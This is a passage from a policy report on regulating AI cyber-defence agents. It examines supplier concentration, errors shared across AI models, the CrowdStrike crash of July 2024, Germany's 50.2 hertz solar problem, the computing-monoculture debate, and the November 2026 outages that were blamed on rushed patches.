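Epic also won nearly 70% of hospitals' purchasing decisions in 2024, years after almost every hospital had a system, so a rush to collect incentive payments can't explain those wins. Most likely, scale and shared data would have concentrated this market anyway, and HITECH sped that up by making thousands of hospitals choose a system within a few years, when only a few suppliers could handle large projects.

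Hospitals have less reason to converge on one supplier for defence agents than for health records, because a hospital gains little if its neighbour runs the same agent, although a supplier that monitors more networks may recognise new attacks sooner. But HITECH's funding drew new suppliers into the market, particularly those selling cheap web-based systems to small practices, and an unfunded requirement for agents would not provide that money.

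It is also hard to choose how demanding certification should be. A costly test keeps out small suppliers that an easier one would admit. But Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that HITECH's weak standards also let in inferior products, which pushed hospitals towards better-performing suppliers such as Epic.

### Security software and the models beneath it

EDR is the closest thing to a defence agent that many organisations already own, and its market is far less concentrated than the one for hospital records. The research company IDC put CrowdStrike's share of the worldwide market at 17.7% and Microsoft's at 16.4% in the year to June 2022, according to CrowdStrike's *IDC Worldwide Modern Endpoint Security Market Share Report, July 2021-June 2022*. Those two shares add about 580 points to the index. Even if every other supplier had been as large as Microsoft, the index would have been under 1,700.

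In the broader market for protecting company computers, the top six companies increased their combined share from 48.7% in 2021 to 55.2% in 2022 (IDC, 2023). Microsoft has since taken the lead, according to IDC figures for 2024 that it cited in 2025. But IDC's *Parsing the Modern Endpoint Protection Market* (2025) describes a fragmented market with no dominant supplier, although many buyers want to deal with fewer companies.

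American federal agencies have had to adopt EDR since 2021, yet four years later the worldwide market was still divided, which suggests that a product requirement does not always produce a near-monopoly. But those agencies are only a small part of worldwide demand, so a rule that covered every bank, hospital and utility could have a stronger effect. Worldwide shares may also hide local concentration, such as a single supplier serving most of a country's hospitals.

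The model layer has fewer suppliers. Many companies can build a defence agent, but few can afford to train a leading AI model, so most agents will probably run on models from a handful of developers, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States and a few companies in China. How serious this is depends on which model each agent uses. Overall AI market shares don't show that, and a hospital can't work it out from an agent's brand name. A supplier can also switch models in an update, which could raise the model-layer index overnight without any customer buying anything.

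Some Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download and run. An agent built on such a copy keeps working if the developer's service fails or the developer withdraws access, so operators can share a model without depending on one company's computers. However, a prompt injection that works against one agent might well work against another running an identical copy.

Developers and governments decide who may use the strongest cyber models. Anthropic does so through Project Glasswing, and the American government through the export restrictions that held up India's request for Mythos. Such limits make sense because a model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers.

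But the limits on access to the most capable AI models also favour some security companies over others, even though no security regulator selected those companies. A company with access can build a better agent than a rival without it. If a regulator then required operators to use the most capable AI available, it would steer them towards the few suppliers with access. A requirement based on results, such as how many staged break-ins an agent contains, would at least let a supplier with a weaker model compete through better engineering.

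### Sharing one service on purpose

Regulators sometimes want concentration. India's two main stock exchanges, NSE and BSE, set up the Market SOC, a shared centre that monitors members' systems around the clock. It had 376 members by March 2026. In its May 2026 circular, SEBI, the market regulator, told all eligible firms that had not yet joined to do so quickly, and told market institutions such as the exchanges to run workshops to help them connect.

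The savings for a small firm are large. As a rough illustration, a centre with ten analysts on duty at all times would need about 50 employees. At the $100,000 each assumed earlier for the rural hospital, they would cost $5 million a year, or about $13,300 for each of 376 members. A firm that staffed a single desk around the clock by itself would pay at least $500,000. Indian salaries are lower, but the ratio would be similar. A shared centre can also spot an attack on one broker and warn the rest the same morning.

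A group of firms that all use one centre scores 10,000, the maximum, on the concentration index. For many small firms, though, the alternative to a shared centre is having nobody to monitor their systems at night.

A breach in South Korea shows the risk of many firms sharing one supplier. In September 2025 the ransomware group Qilin began publishing data stolen from South Korean financial firms, most of them asset managers. *The Korean Leaks*, an analysis by the security company Bitdefender, traces a sudden jump in the country's ransomware figures to a managed service provider, a company that runs other firms' computer systems. The provider, GJTec, had privileged remote access to the servers of more than 20 asset managers, according to CybersecAsia.

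The attackers broke into GJTec and used its valid login details to enter its customers' networks, so they didn't have to defeat each firm's defences separately. Black Kite's *Korean Leaks Campaign Compromises 32 Financial Firms Through a Single MSP* reports that the attackers stole more than a million files, totalling over two terabytes. KBI Media's *The Korean Leaks* counts 33 victims in the campaign, 28 of them publicly known. The country's privacy regulator opened an investigation, and the government proposed letting regulators investigate at the first sign of a breach without waiting for the victim to report it.

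The asset managers had hired GJTec because running everything alone costs too much, which is much the same reason that small brokers join the Market SOC. GJTec was not a large company, and a concentration index for South Korea's whole IT services market would probably not have flagged it. Only someone who counted suppliers among asset managers could have seen the risk.

The two services have different levels of access to their members' systems. GJTec managed servers and had standing rights to enter them. SEBI describes the Market SOC as providing monitoring and threat detection, which mostly requires reading members' logs. An intruder in a centre that can only read logs would learn a lot about 376 firms' weaknesses but couldn't use the centre's own access to shut their systems down. Members would lose that protection if the centre began to isolate their machines or install patches for them.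 SEBI has asked for plans for autonomous mitigation, which gives small firms a reason to request these services, because the centre would be the cheapest place to run a defence agent.

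## How one fault stops many operators at once

When operators share a supplier, more of their failures happen on the same day, even if failures don't become more common.

### A thousand operators

Suppose a country has 1,000 operators, and each has a 1% chance per year of being stopped by a failure of its defence agent. On average, ten operators are stopped each year, whether each has its own product or they all share one.

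If 1,000 operators all use different products that fail independently, there are between 4 and 16 failures in most years. If they all share one product, and the only possible failure is a fault in that product, all 1,000 fail together in one year out of 100 and none fail in the other 99.

If four suppliers each serve 250 operators, the chance that at least one fails in a given year is 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%. The chance that all four fail in the same year is 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million.

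| Arrangement | Years with any failure | Usual number of operators affected | Years in which all 1,000 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 separate products | Almost all | About 10, at different times | Effectively none |
| Four equal suppliers | 3.9% | 250 | 1 in 100 million |
| One supplier | 1% | 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

Diversity therefore makes smaller failures more frequent and a total failure extremely rare. This is usually worthwhile because damage tends to grow faster than the number of operators that fail. Suppose the country's technicians can repair 100 operators a day. Ten separate failures cause ten operator-days of outage. If 250 operators fail together, some wait three days and the total is 450 operator-days. If all 1,000 fail together, the last ones wait ten days and the total is 5,500.

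Multiplying the loss from each event by how often it happens gives an average yearly loss of 10 operator-days with separate products, about 18 with four suppliers and 55 with one. On these figures, a single supplier would do as little damage as the four only if it failed about a third as often as each of them. That is possible, since a large company can afford more testing.

Having four suppliers can also be worse than having one. If a country can't cope with losing even a quarter of its hospitals, it will face intolerable failures about four times as often with four suppliers as with one.

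### Two defences in one hospital

An operator can also protect itself by running two defences, so that one catches what the other misses. How much this helps depends on how often they fail for the same reason. Engineers who design safety systems estimate this with the beta-factor model. Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, defines β as the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with the other components.

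Suppose a hospital has two security products, and each misses a given break-in with probability p. A shared cause accounts for βp of that probability, and separate causes account for the remaining (1−β)p. Both products miss the break-in if the shared cause occurs, or if each fails separately at the same time:

P(both fail) = βp + ((1−β)p)²

With p = 0.05 and β = 0.2, the shared part is 0.01 and the separate part is 0.04² = 0.0016, so the chance that both products miss a break-in is 0.0116. If the products were independent, it would be 0.05² = 0.0025. Out of 10,000 break-ins, one product alone would miss 500, two independent products would miss 25, and these two would miss 116. The second product is still well worth having, but much less useful than its separate test results suggest.

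Most of those 116 misses come from the shared cause. If the suppliers fixed every fault that affected only one product, the hospital would still miss 100 break-ins.

A β of 0.2, or 20%, is high for industrial equipment. Rausand describes a checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems, that produces values from 0.5% to 10%, depending on the equipment. The checklist has about 40 questions on topics such as physical separation, differences in design and staff training. With a β of 10%, the hospital would miss about 70 break-ins, nearly three times as many as with independent products.

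Nobody has a comparable checklist for defence agents, but Rausand's list of factors that link failures, which includes shared design, software, procedures and maintenance staff, is easy to apply to them. Two agents of different brands could run on the same AI model, read the same logs and depend on the same administrator's settings, so a β of 0.2 may even be too low for them.

The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause always brings down every component. With ten components, it allows for one failure or all ten, but never four. It also keeps each component's total failure rate fixed, so when engineers remove a shared cause, the model counts those failures as separate ones instead of subtracting them. Rausand notes that people often forget to correct for this.

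### Programmers who make the same mistakes

The obvious way to lower β is to have a different team build each product. In the 1980s many software engineers hoped this would make failures independent. They proposed N-version programming, which runs several versions of a critical program at once and takes a majority vote.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, without discussing the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random acceptance tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on one million more.

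Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to a calculation in *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog The Shape of Code. On two of the tests, eight programs failed.

Some of the shared mistakes were in geometry. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Shared teaching can't explain these errors, because the common faults Knight and Leveson first analysed all involved students from both universities. The researchers suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people tend to go wrong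 in the same places.

The researchers were cautious in their conclusions because they had studied only one small program and most of the students had little professional experience. They wrote that multiple versions could still be useful, but would be less reliable than the theory predicted.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using AI coding agents instead of the students. According to The Shape of Code, agents from five companies wrote 69 versions, 23 in each of three programming languages.

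| Programs | Joint failures expected if independent | Joint failures observed |
|---|---|---|
| Students, 1986 (Pascal) | 127 | 1,255 |
| AI agents, 2026 (Pascal) | 6 | 426 |
| AI agents, 2026 (Python) | 57 | 424 |
| AI agents, 2026 (Rust) | 6 | 424 |

The agents' programs failed less often than the students', but when they did fail, they were much more likely to fail together. In Pascal and Rust, there were about 70 times as many joint failures as would be expected if the programs failed independently, compared with ten times for the students. The totals were almost identical in all three languages, which suggests that the agents misunderstood the same few cases whatever language they wrote in.

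All these programs came from one specification. Knight and Leveson had checked theirs carefully and didn't blame it for the shared faults, but Ron and colleagues cite later research that found gaps and ambiguities in specifications were an important source of such faults. A regulator that publishes one technical standard for defence agents would be writing a specification for the whole market. If the standard omits a kind of attack, every supplier may build an agent that misses it.

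### Errors that AI models share

A hospital doesn't write its own software, so it matters more in practice whether agents that run on different AI models make different mistakes. Tests on other topics suggest that they often make the same ones.

The broadest evidence comes from Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* uses answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one dataset, with 71 models and three wrong answers per question, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had guessed at random. On another, with 349 models and usually more answers to choose from, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

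Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A rule that requires the best available AI would therefore push operators towards the models whose mistakes are most alike. But these models also make fewer mistakes in total, so an operator could still be safer with two of them than with two less accurate models.

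A brand name is a poor guide to how different two models are. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed. The researchers knew of no public statement that the two were related.

They also simulated a job market in which 20 companies ranked applicants with AI and each interviewed its top quarter. If the rankings had been random, only 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews (0.75²⁰). When each company used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Part of that gap is reasonable, since good judges should agree on weak candidates. The equivalent for defence agents would be an attack that gets past 20 operators, even though each chose its agent separately.

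More recent tests also found that different AI models tend to make the same errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect match. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

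But at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so they rarely all failed together. A hospital could make some use of this by having staff check any alert that either of two agents raises. This would catch more attacks but also produce more false alarms. Requiring both agents to agree before they isolate a machine is less reassuring, because both may be wrong about the same machine.

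None of these studies used security alerts. Multiple-choice questions often include a tempting wrong answer, which raises agreement between models, and attackers' traces in a log may not have the same effect. On the other hand, a determined attacker could keep adjusting an attack until every model misses it, whereas exam writers don't usually tune their questions to defeat every model.

### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

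The largest shared failure of security software so far happened on 19 July 2024, when the American company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to its EDR product, Falcon, and computers around the world crashed. The failure didn't involve an attacker or a language model.

CrowdStrike's Falcon runs a program called the sensor on each computer. CrowdStrike tests sensor updates extensively and releases them fairly slowly, but it sends out small files describing new attack techniques much more quickly. These files contain search patterns and settings rather than program code.

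The problem began in February 2024, when CrowdStrike added a way to detect attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the new feature's definition listed 21 items of information to check, but the sensor supplied only 20. This did no harm for five months because the detection patterns accepted any value for the 21st item, so the sensor never looked at it.

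One of two new patterns in the July file required a particular value for the 21st item. CrowdStrike's checking tool compared the file with the written definition, which listed 21 items, and passed it. When the sensors tried to read the 21st item, they read memory beyond the end of the list they had been given.

When this kind of error occurs in an ordinary program, Windows closes that program. Falcon's sensor runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a program can see everything that happens on the computer and block an attack before it takes effect. Nothing beneath the kernel can contain an error there, so Windows shuts down the whole machine to avoid damaging its data.

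The sensor also loads early when a computer starts, so that malware can't start first. As a result, many machines crashed again every time they restarted, often before they could download a corrected file. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, but staff had to go to many of the computers, start each one in a special mode and delete the file by hand. If a disk was encrypted, they first had to find its recovery key. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the crash.

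Testing and certification had not caught the fault. CrowdStrike submits each new version of the sensor to a Microsoft certification programme, which tests it with the attack-pattern files available at the time, so the test did not cover a file written five months later. A regulator that certified defence agents would face the same gap whenever a supplier changed an agent's instructions or the model behind it.

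### What the crash cost

Microsoft estimated that the crash affected 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1% of the total. The damage was disproportionate because CrowdStrike sells mainly to large organisations, including airlines, banks and hospitals.

Researchers at the University of California San Diego had been scanning the internet-facing systems of American hospitals, and published their findings on the crash in *JAMA Network Open* in 2025. They saw signs of disruption at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, about a third. Of the 1,098 services that went down, they identified 239 as directly involved in patient care, including access to health records and monitoring of unborn babies. More than half of the services came back within six hours.

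CrowdStrike called the study "junk science". The researchers observed the outages from outside, so they couldn't confirm that the update caused every one, and they didn't measure whether patients were harmed. But it is hard to find another explanation for so many hospitals losing services within the same few hours.

The insurance analysts Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. Health care companies lost the most, at about $1.9 billion, followed by banks at about $1.1 billion. Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10 to 20% of the total. These figures are rough because they come from a model, not company accounts.

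The damage also depended heavily on how well each organisation recovered. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its losses at $500 million, while other large American airlines that used the same software recovered much sooner. One shared fault can therefore have very different effects on operators that seem equally exposed.

### Did regulation spread the software?

The CrowdStrike crash is good evidence that shared security software can fail at many operators at once, but weaker evidence about the effects of requiring such software. No major rule required CrowdStrike's product by name. The federal order to adopt EDR covered only government agencies, while most of the affected computers belonged to private organisations, and New York's EDR rule did not take effect until ten months after the crash.

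Softer pressure from insurers and New York's regulator had been building for years, but nobody seems to have measured how many CrowdStrike customers bought EDR because of it. Many would probably have bought it anyway to protect themselves from ransomware.

Regulation may also have contributed. After the crash, a Microsoft spokesman told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company couldn't close off the Windows kernel, as Apple had done with its system, because of a 2009 understanding with the European Commission. Microsoft had agreed to give other companies' security products the same access to Windows as its own. The Commission replied that Microsoft was free to change its security arrangements within competition law and had never raised the concern. Either way, a measure meant to keep several suppliers in the market can also leave more companies' software able to crash the machine.

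A mandate would increase the number of operators exposed to such a failure. A small water utility with no EDR operated normally on 19 July 2024, but it was easier to break into for the rest of the year, so avoiding such failures is a weak argument for going without EDR.

### What changed after July 2024

CrowdStrike corrected the number of items, added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of a list, and began testing each field with specific values. More importantly, it now releases new attack patterns in stages, starting with a small group of computers, and customers can choose when and where to install them.

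Staged release is probably the most useful of these changes, because it limits damage from faults that nobody foresaw. If an update went to only 1% of computers for the first hour, a crash like the one in July would have hit about 85,000 machines before CrowdStrike could stop it, instead of 8.5 million. But the other 99% would wait an hour longer for protection against a new attack, which could matter against attackers as fast as those in the PaperCut campaign.

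Microsoft has tried to make crashes easier to repair and less likely. It built a recovery feature that automatically downloads a fix when a computer can't start, and it now expects security companies to release updates gradually. In 2025 it began testing a way for these companies to run their products outside the kernel. CrowdStrike had warned after the crash that Windows needed significant work before a robust security product could work without a kernel component.

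Moving a defence agent out of the kernel would prevent this kind of crash, but the agent would still have permission to disconnect machines. If it wrongly identified every computer in a hospital as infected, it could shut the hospital down without any software crashing.

### Germany's 50.2 hertz rule

A shared rule can cause the same trouble as a shared product. Electricity in Europe alternates at a frequency of 50 hertz, or 50 cycles per second. The frequency rises when power stations produce more than customers use and falls when they produce less.

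Technical rules introduced in Germany in 2005 and 2006 required small generators, including rooftop solar panels, to switch off immediately if the grid frequency reached 50.2 hertz. Solar power was then too small a part of the supply for a simultaneous shutdown to be a concern. By 2012 Germany had about 31 gigawatts of solar capacity, according to Döring, an engineer at the consultancy Ecofys, and about 70% of it was on the low-voltage network that the rules covered.

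On a sunny day, a small surplus of power could have raised the grid's frequency to 50.2 hertz, at which point the inverters that connect solar panels to the grid would all have disconnected at once. The German economics ministry (BMWi) page *Grid-related ancillary services* puts the sudden loss at around 9 gigawatts, while Döring gives a worst case of about 14. The European grid kept only enough reserve to replace 3 gigawatts, so the disconnection rule, which was meant to protect the grid, could have blacked out much of it.

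This was a realistic danger. The frequency in Germany had reached 50.2 hertz during the Italian blackout of 2003 and again during a European grid failure in 2006, both at a time when Germany had far fewer solar panels.

The repair was slow because technicians had to visit most of the systems. The *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011) by FNN, a German forum of network engineers, estimated that about 315,000 systems needed new settings, which would cost €65 million to €175 million, or roughly €200 to €550 per system. Döring later put the number of systems at about 400,000. A July 2012 ordinance set a deadline of the end of 2014, and electricity customers paid for the work through network charges and a levy.

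That deadline was never realistic for 400,000 systems, because installers could manage at most 11,000 a month, or about 319,000 in the 29 months available. In August 2014, four months before the deadline, pv magazine (2014) reported in a headline that 200,000 were done.

The engineers' solution was to make the inverters behave differently from each other. FNN proposed that some should reduce their output gradually as the frequency rose, and that others should switch off at different frequencies depending on their type. As with the four suppliers, nine gigawatts in one block is three times the European reserve, but each of four 2.25-gigawatt blocks fits within it. If switching off the first block removes enough of the surplus, the others stay on.

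Since 2018, solar inverters across Europe have had to reduce their output gradually when grid frequency rises too high, according to Clean Energy Wire, and this has already helped to steady the grid. Germany then found a similar problem at low frequency. Wind farms, biomass plants and other generators with a total capacity of 27 gigawatts would have switched off if the frequency fell to 49.5 hertz, just when the grid most needed their power. BMWi reported that about 21,000 of these installations also needed new settings.

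None of the inverters had malfunctioned, and they came from many companies, so counting suppliers would not have revealed the danger. Regulators could create a similar danger with defence agents. Suppose a rule told every agent to isolate any server that received more than a set number of suspicious requests in a minute. The rule might work well at ten hospitals, but if every hospital followed it, an attacker could take them all offline by sending enough suspicious requests, without breaking into any of them.

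### The case against monoculture

A monoculture is a field planted with a single variety of crop. It is efficient until a disease arrives that the variety can't resist, as happened with potatoes in Ireland in the 1840s. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) applied the idea to computers at a time when Microsoft supplied over 90% of the operating systems on personal computers.

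They argued that buying identical spares protects only against random breakdowns. A spare computer is useful if the first one's disk fails, but not if both have the same flaw and an attack can reach both. They were most worried about worms, programs that turn each infected computer into a new attacker. The Slammer worm spread so fast in 2003 because it rarely encountered a different kind of computer.

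Geer and colleagues wanted governments to cap each operating system at half of the computers in any critical industry. In the example of 1,000 operators, if two suppliers split the market equally, all of them would fail together once in 10,000 years instead of once in 100. But 500 operators would still fail together about once every 50 years. For defence agents, the cap would also have to cover the AI models inside them.

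The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which published the paper, had long campaigned against Microsoft's market power, and some of its members competed with Microsoft. But the argument doesn't depend on which company is dominant. *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* quotes Geer later telling a reporter that a monoculture of the rival system Linux would be just as bad.

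In *Monoculture on the Back of the Envelope* (2005), Geer calculated the risk to a network of 5,000 identical computers in which an infection on any one spreads to the rest. If each computer's own risk of infection is x, the chance that the network escapes is (1−x)⁵⁰⁰⁰, which falls to one half when x is only about 1 in 7,200. Geer concluded that an organisation could either abandon monoculture to survive, or accept it and use the uniformity to manage every machine equally well.

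### What the critics say

Many security staff prefer uniformity because diversity is expensive. Dave Aucsmith of Microsoft replied to Geer in *Monoculture* (2003) that an airline standardises its aircraft to save on purchases and maintenance, rather than buying many types in case a design fault grounds one. That is true for one airline, but it doesn't follow that a country should want all its airlines to fly the same aircraft. When regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, people could still fly because plenty of other models were in service.

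Schneier, who co-wrote the paper, later had doubts. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) argued that computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, settings and patches. The Storm worm, for example, infected at most ten million of more than a billion possible victims. He also thought that experts could protect one system better than less skilled staff could protect two, and that using two systems is little better than using one. A network with two systems may even be less safe, since an attacker can enter through whichever is weaker.

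Local differences between computers and networks can limit the spread of a worm, but they offer much less protection against a faulty update to a centrally updated security product. Firewalls let the update through because it comes from a trusted supplier. CrowdStrike's faulty file reached computers with many different settings and networks, although Macs and Linux machines were not affected.

The objection about the weaker system applies inside one organisation. A hospital that runs two defence agents gives attackers two programs with privileged access to target, and needs staff who understand both. If two hospitals each run a different agent, neither gives attackers an extra way in, and a fault in one agent leaves the other hospital working. The case for diversity is therefore much stronger across a sector than within one operator, but individual hospitals have little reason to choose a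 less common product for the sector's benefit.

### Attackers who can afford to be thorough

In 2026 Scott Orton, who runs the security company Owl Cyber Defense, raised a newer objection in SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Has Changed the Critical Infrastructure Threat Equation*. American infrastructure is a mixture of many owners and systems, and people have long assumed that this makes a common attack difficult. Orton argues that one advanced AI model can now analyse and exploit many different systems quickly. Defenders would then face many separate attacks, with no common patch to stop them.

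Orton offers no data, and his company sells equipment for separating networks, but his reasoning is plausible. If finding a usable flaw in a product costs a skilled team $1 million, attacking four products costs $4 million, and most attackers will attack only one. If AI cuts the cost to $50,000 per product, attacking all four costs $200,000. Diversity still makes the attack four times as expensive, but no longer makes it unaffordable.

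In the beta-factor model, a capable attacker is a shared cause that can make products fail together even if they have nothing else in common. Suppose that in a tenth of the cases where one of the four suppliers fails, an attacker has found flaws in all four suppliers' products and exploits them together. The chance that all 1,000 operators fail in a given year is then about 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000. This is about 100,000 times the 1 in 100 million chance for independent suppliers, but only a tenth of the chance with a single supplier.

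The PaperCut attacks don't show how large that fraction is. The attacker's agents all went after one program, which suggests that a widely shared flaw was still the easiest target in August 2026. Orton's argument also concerns only deliberate attacks. CrowdStrike's faulty file and the 50.2 hertz rule involved no attacker, and diversity protects operators against such accidents as well as it did before.

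## Repair deadlines and the outages of November 2026

Operators can also fail together when they all rush to install patches at the same time. Between 12 and 17 November 2026, Microsoft's email service, American air traffic, several large banks, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) all had serious outages. There is no sign that an attacker caused any of them. Senator Mark Warner and others blamed a rush to patch flaws that AI had found. If they are right, regulators could cause more outages by pushing operators to patch faster.

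### How more patches lead to more outages

Operators need to test patches before installing them because even a patch that fixes its flaw can break another program that depends on how the old version behaved.

Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 security flaws in October 2026, compared with about 170 a year earlier, according to *Wall Street Journal* figures cited in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Suppose each fix independently has a 0.1% chance of breaking a critical service. The chance that at least one of n fixes breaks a service is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 16% for 170 fixes and 75% for 1,400.

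To keep the chance of at least one breakage at 16% with 1,400 patches, an operator would have to cut the risk per patch to about an eighth of its current level. That risk is more likely to rise, because the same staff now have about an eighth of the time to test each patch. If haste doubles it to 0.2%, the chance of at least one breakage rises to 94%.

The real figures for a typical operator are probably lower, because few operators run every Microsoft product and Microsoft bundles many fixes into packages that customers test and install as one. But operators also have to install patches from many other suppliers, and patches can interfere with each other. 170 patches form about 14,000 possible pairs, and 1,400 form almost a million. When a service fails after a large batch, finding the patch responsible also takes longer.

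Large operators can hire people to do some of the patching. Bank of America disclosed in October that it had hired 1,000 contractors to patch flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, according to a CNBC report cited by Forlini (2026) in *'A failure of implementation'*. The bank still had an outage in November. A rural hospital with two IT staff has far less capacity to test patches.

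### Microsoft's July fix

At 4:20 pm UTC on Thursday 12 November, users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, began to lose access to their mailboxes. The outage lasted almost 24 hours. Microsoft's *Preliminary Post Incident Report* (2026) blames three problems that coincided in the gateway, the group of servers through which users reach many of the company's services:

- A fix that Microsoft began to roll out in July contained a hidden defect. Under certain loads it exhausted a server's processor and memory.
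- About 15 hours before the outage, the Teams chat service automatically switched to this gateway from a separate one, which added traffic.
- Nearly 14% of the gateway's server capacity was already out of service for an unrelated reason.

With 14% of capacity missing, each remaining server had to carry about 16% more traffic (1 ÷ 0.86). When one froze, its traffic moved to the others and made them more likely to freeze. In less than two hours the failure had spread through the whole gateway, and at the worst point more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. A separate fault had disabled the barriers between regions that should have contained the failure. Servers that engineers brought back froze again under the waiting traffic.

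Microsoft took several weeks to release this fix in stages, and it then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Staged release, which CrowdStrike also adopted after its 2024 crash, is good at catching faults that appear soon after installation, but this fault appeared only under an unusual load. Microsoft's load tests missed it partly because they tended to use weaker machines with fewer processor cores, while the fault was worse on newer machines with more cores. By November the fix was too old for the usual tools to undo quickly.

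Microsoft keeps two gateways of different designs so that services can move from one to the other when something fails. In this case, Teams' move helped trigger the failure. But Teams and several other services recovered earlier because they could move away from the faulty gateway, while Exchange Online was too large to move.

### Flights, banks, Apple and the NSA

The next failure began at about 3:30 pm Eastern time on Friday 13 November, when the network of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) became unstable at 17 of its 22 centres that control long-distance flights. The government stopped departures nationwide until 8:15 pm. Airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights after the stop, though the FAA says it did not directly cause all of them, according to Hanson (2026), in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*.

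The FAA's explanation became more specific over the next two weeks. The day after the stop, Berger and Rose (2026) reported in *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade* that early findings pointed to work by the contractor L3Harris on old technology at a remote site. The FAA then named two locations that had flooded the system with data, including one in Arkansas where L3Harris had been installing a new router, a device that directs network traffic. The agency turned off the same function on more than 60 other routers.

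On 30 November L3Harris said that two types of router were incompatible, and that moving one circuit from copper wire to fibre had made the problem worse. It has asked the router's manufacturer for a software change (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*), so the lasting repair for this outage is itself a patch.

Over the following days, a software bug at JPMorgan Chase led to delays in online banking at other major banks, and Bank of America and Wells Fargo also had outages. Apple's iCloud and Apple Pay failed too. On Tuesday 17 November, the NSA's classified internal network went down. According to IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (2026), the agency said service had deteriorated temporarily during scheduled routine maintenance and that its critical work had continued. MercoPress's *Microsoft, flights,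 banks and now the NSA* (2026) reported no sign of an attack in any of these cases.

### Were rushed patches to blame?

The most direct evidence for the patch explanation comes from the *Washington Sun*. Three people familiar with private talks told it that Wall Street executives and the NSA had blamed the outages on rushed fixes for flaws found by AI. According to Stanciuc's summary, the fixes had temporarily overwhelmed the systems. A spokesperson for Warner, the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, separately told Forlini that badly implemented patches were linked to the bank outages and the NSA outage.

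These two accounts may not be independent, because both come from people around Congress who could have heard the same briefings. Warner was more cautious in his own statement on 17 November, calling the assessment preliminary, and IANS noted that the statement included no technical findings and did not identify any affected system. The banks and the NSA also have some reason to prefer this explanation, since diligent patching is a less embarrassing cause of an outage than careless maintenance.

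Still, rushed patching fits what those organisations said in public. Staff often install patches during scheduled maintenance, and a faulty patch could be the "software bug" at Chase. Rushed patching doesn't fit the flight stop, which began with a hardware upgrade. Microsoft's outage did come from a fix, but Microsoft spent weeks releasing it and didn't say in its account of the cause whether it closed a security flaw. An executive also said that AI tools had not caused the outage. Rushed patching is therefore a plausible cause of the outages at the banks and the NSA, but a poor explanation for the week as a whole.

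The Trump administration described the events as unconnected. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told a House hearing on 18 November that they were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes" (Gooding, 2026, *Trump admin defends response to tech, FAA outages at House hearing*). Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, said he was 98% certain that there had been no cyberattack and blamed new technology running on very old systems (Tangermann, 2026, *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*).

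Clayton and Warner could both be right. Two banks can install different patches on different systems and suffer separate failures that involve no shared product, yet both may have been hurrying for the same reason. The cluster could also be partly coincidence, because once flights and email have failed in the same week, journalists pay more attention to outages they might otherwise have ignored.

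### Who investigates an accident

No federal agency had published a joint account of the outages by the end of November. The Cyber Safety Review Board was the natural body to write one, but it had had no members since the government dismissed them in January 2025. Even with members, it had no power to demand evidence, and none of its three completed reviews concerned an accidental outage, according to Hanson. Microsoft wrote its own report, and the FAA was investigating with L3Harris, the contractor that had been installing the router.

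Congress has two proposals for a successor. The ROOT CAUSE Act, which Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres introduced on 17 November, would create an investigations board for cyber and AI incidents inside CISA. Senator Ed Markey proposed an independent board in September, with the power to compel evidence. Independence is an advantage here because CISA sets patching deadlines for federal agencies, and a board inside CISA might have to judge whether one of those deadlines had caused an outage. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before 3 January 2027. House and Senate committees scheduled hearings on the flight stop for 1 and 2 December.

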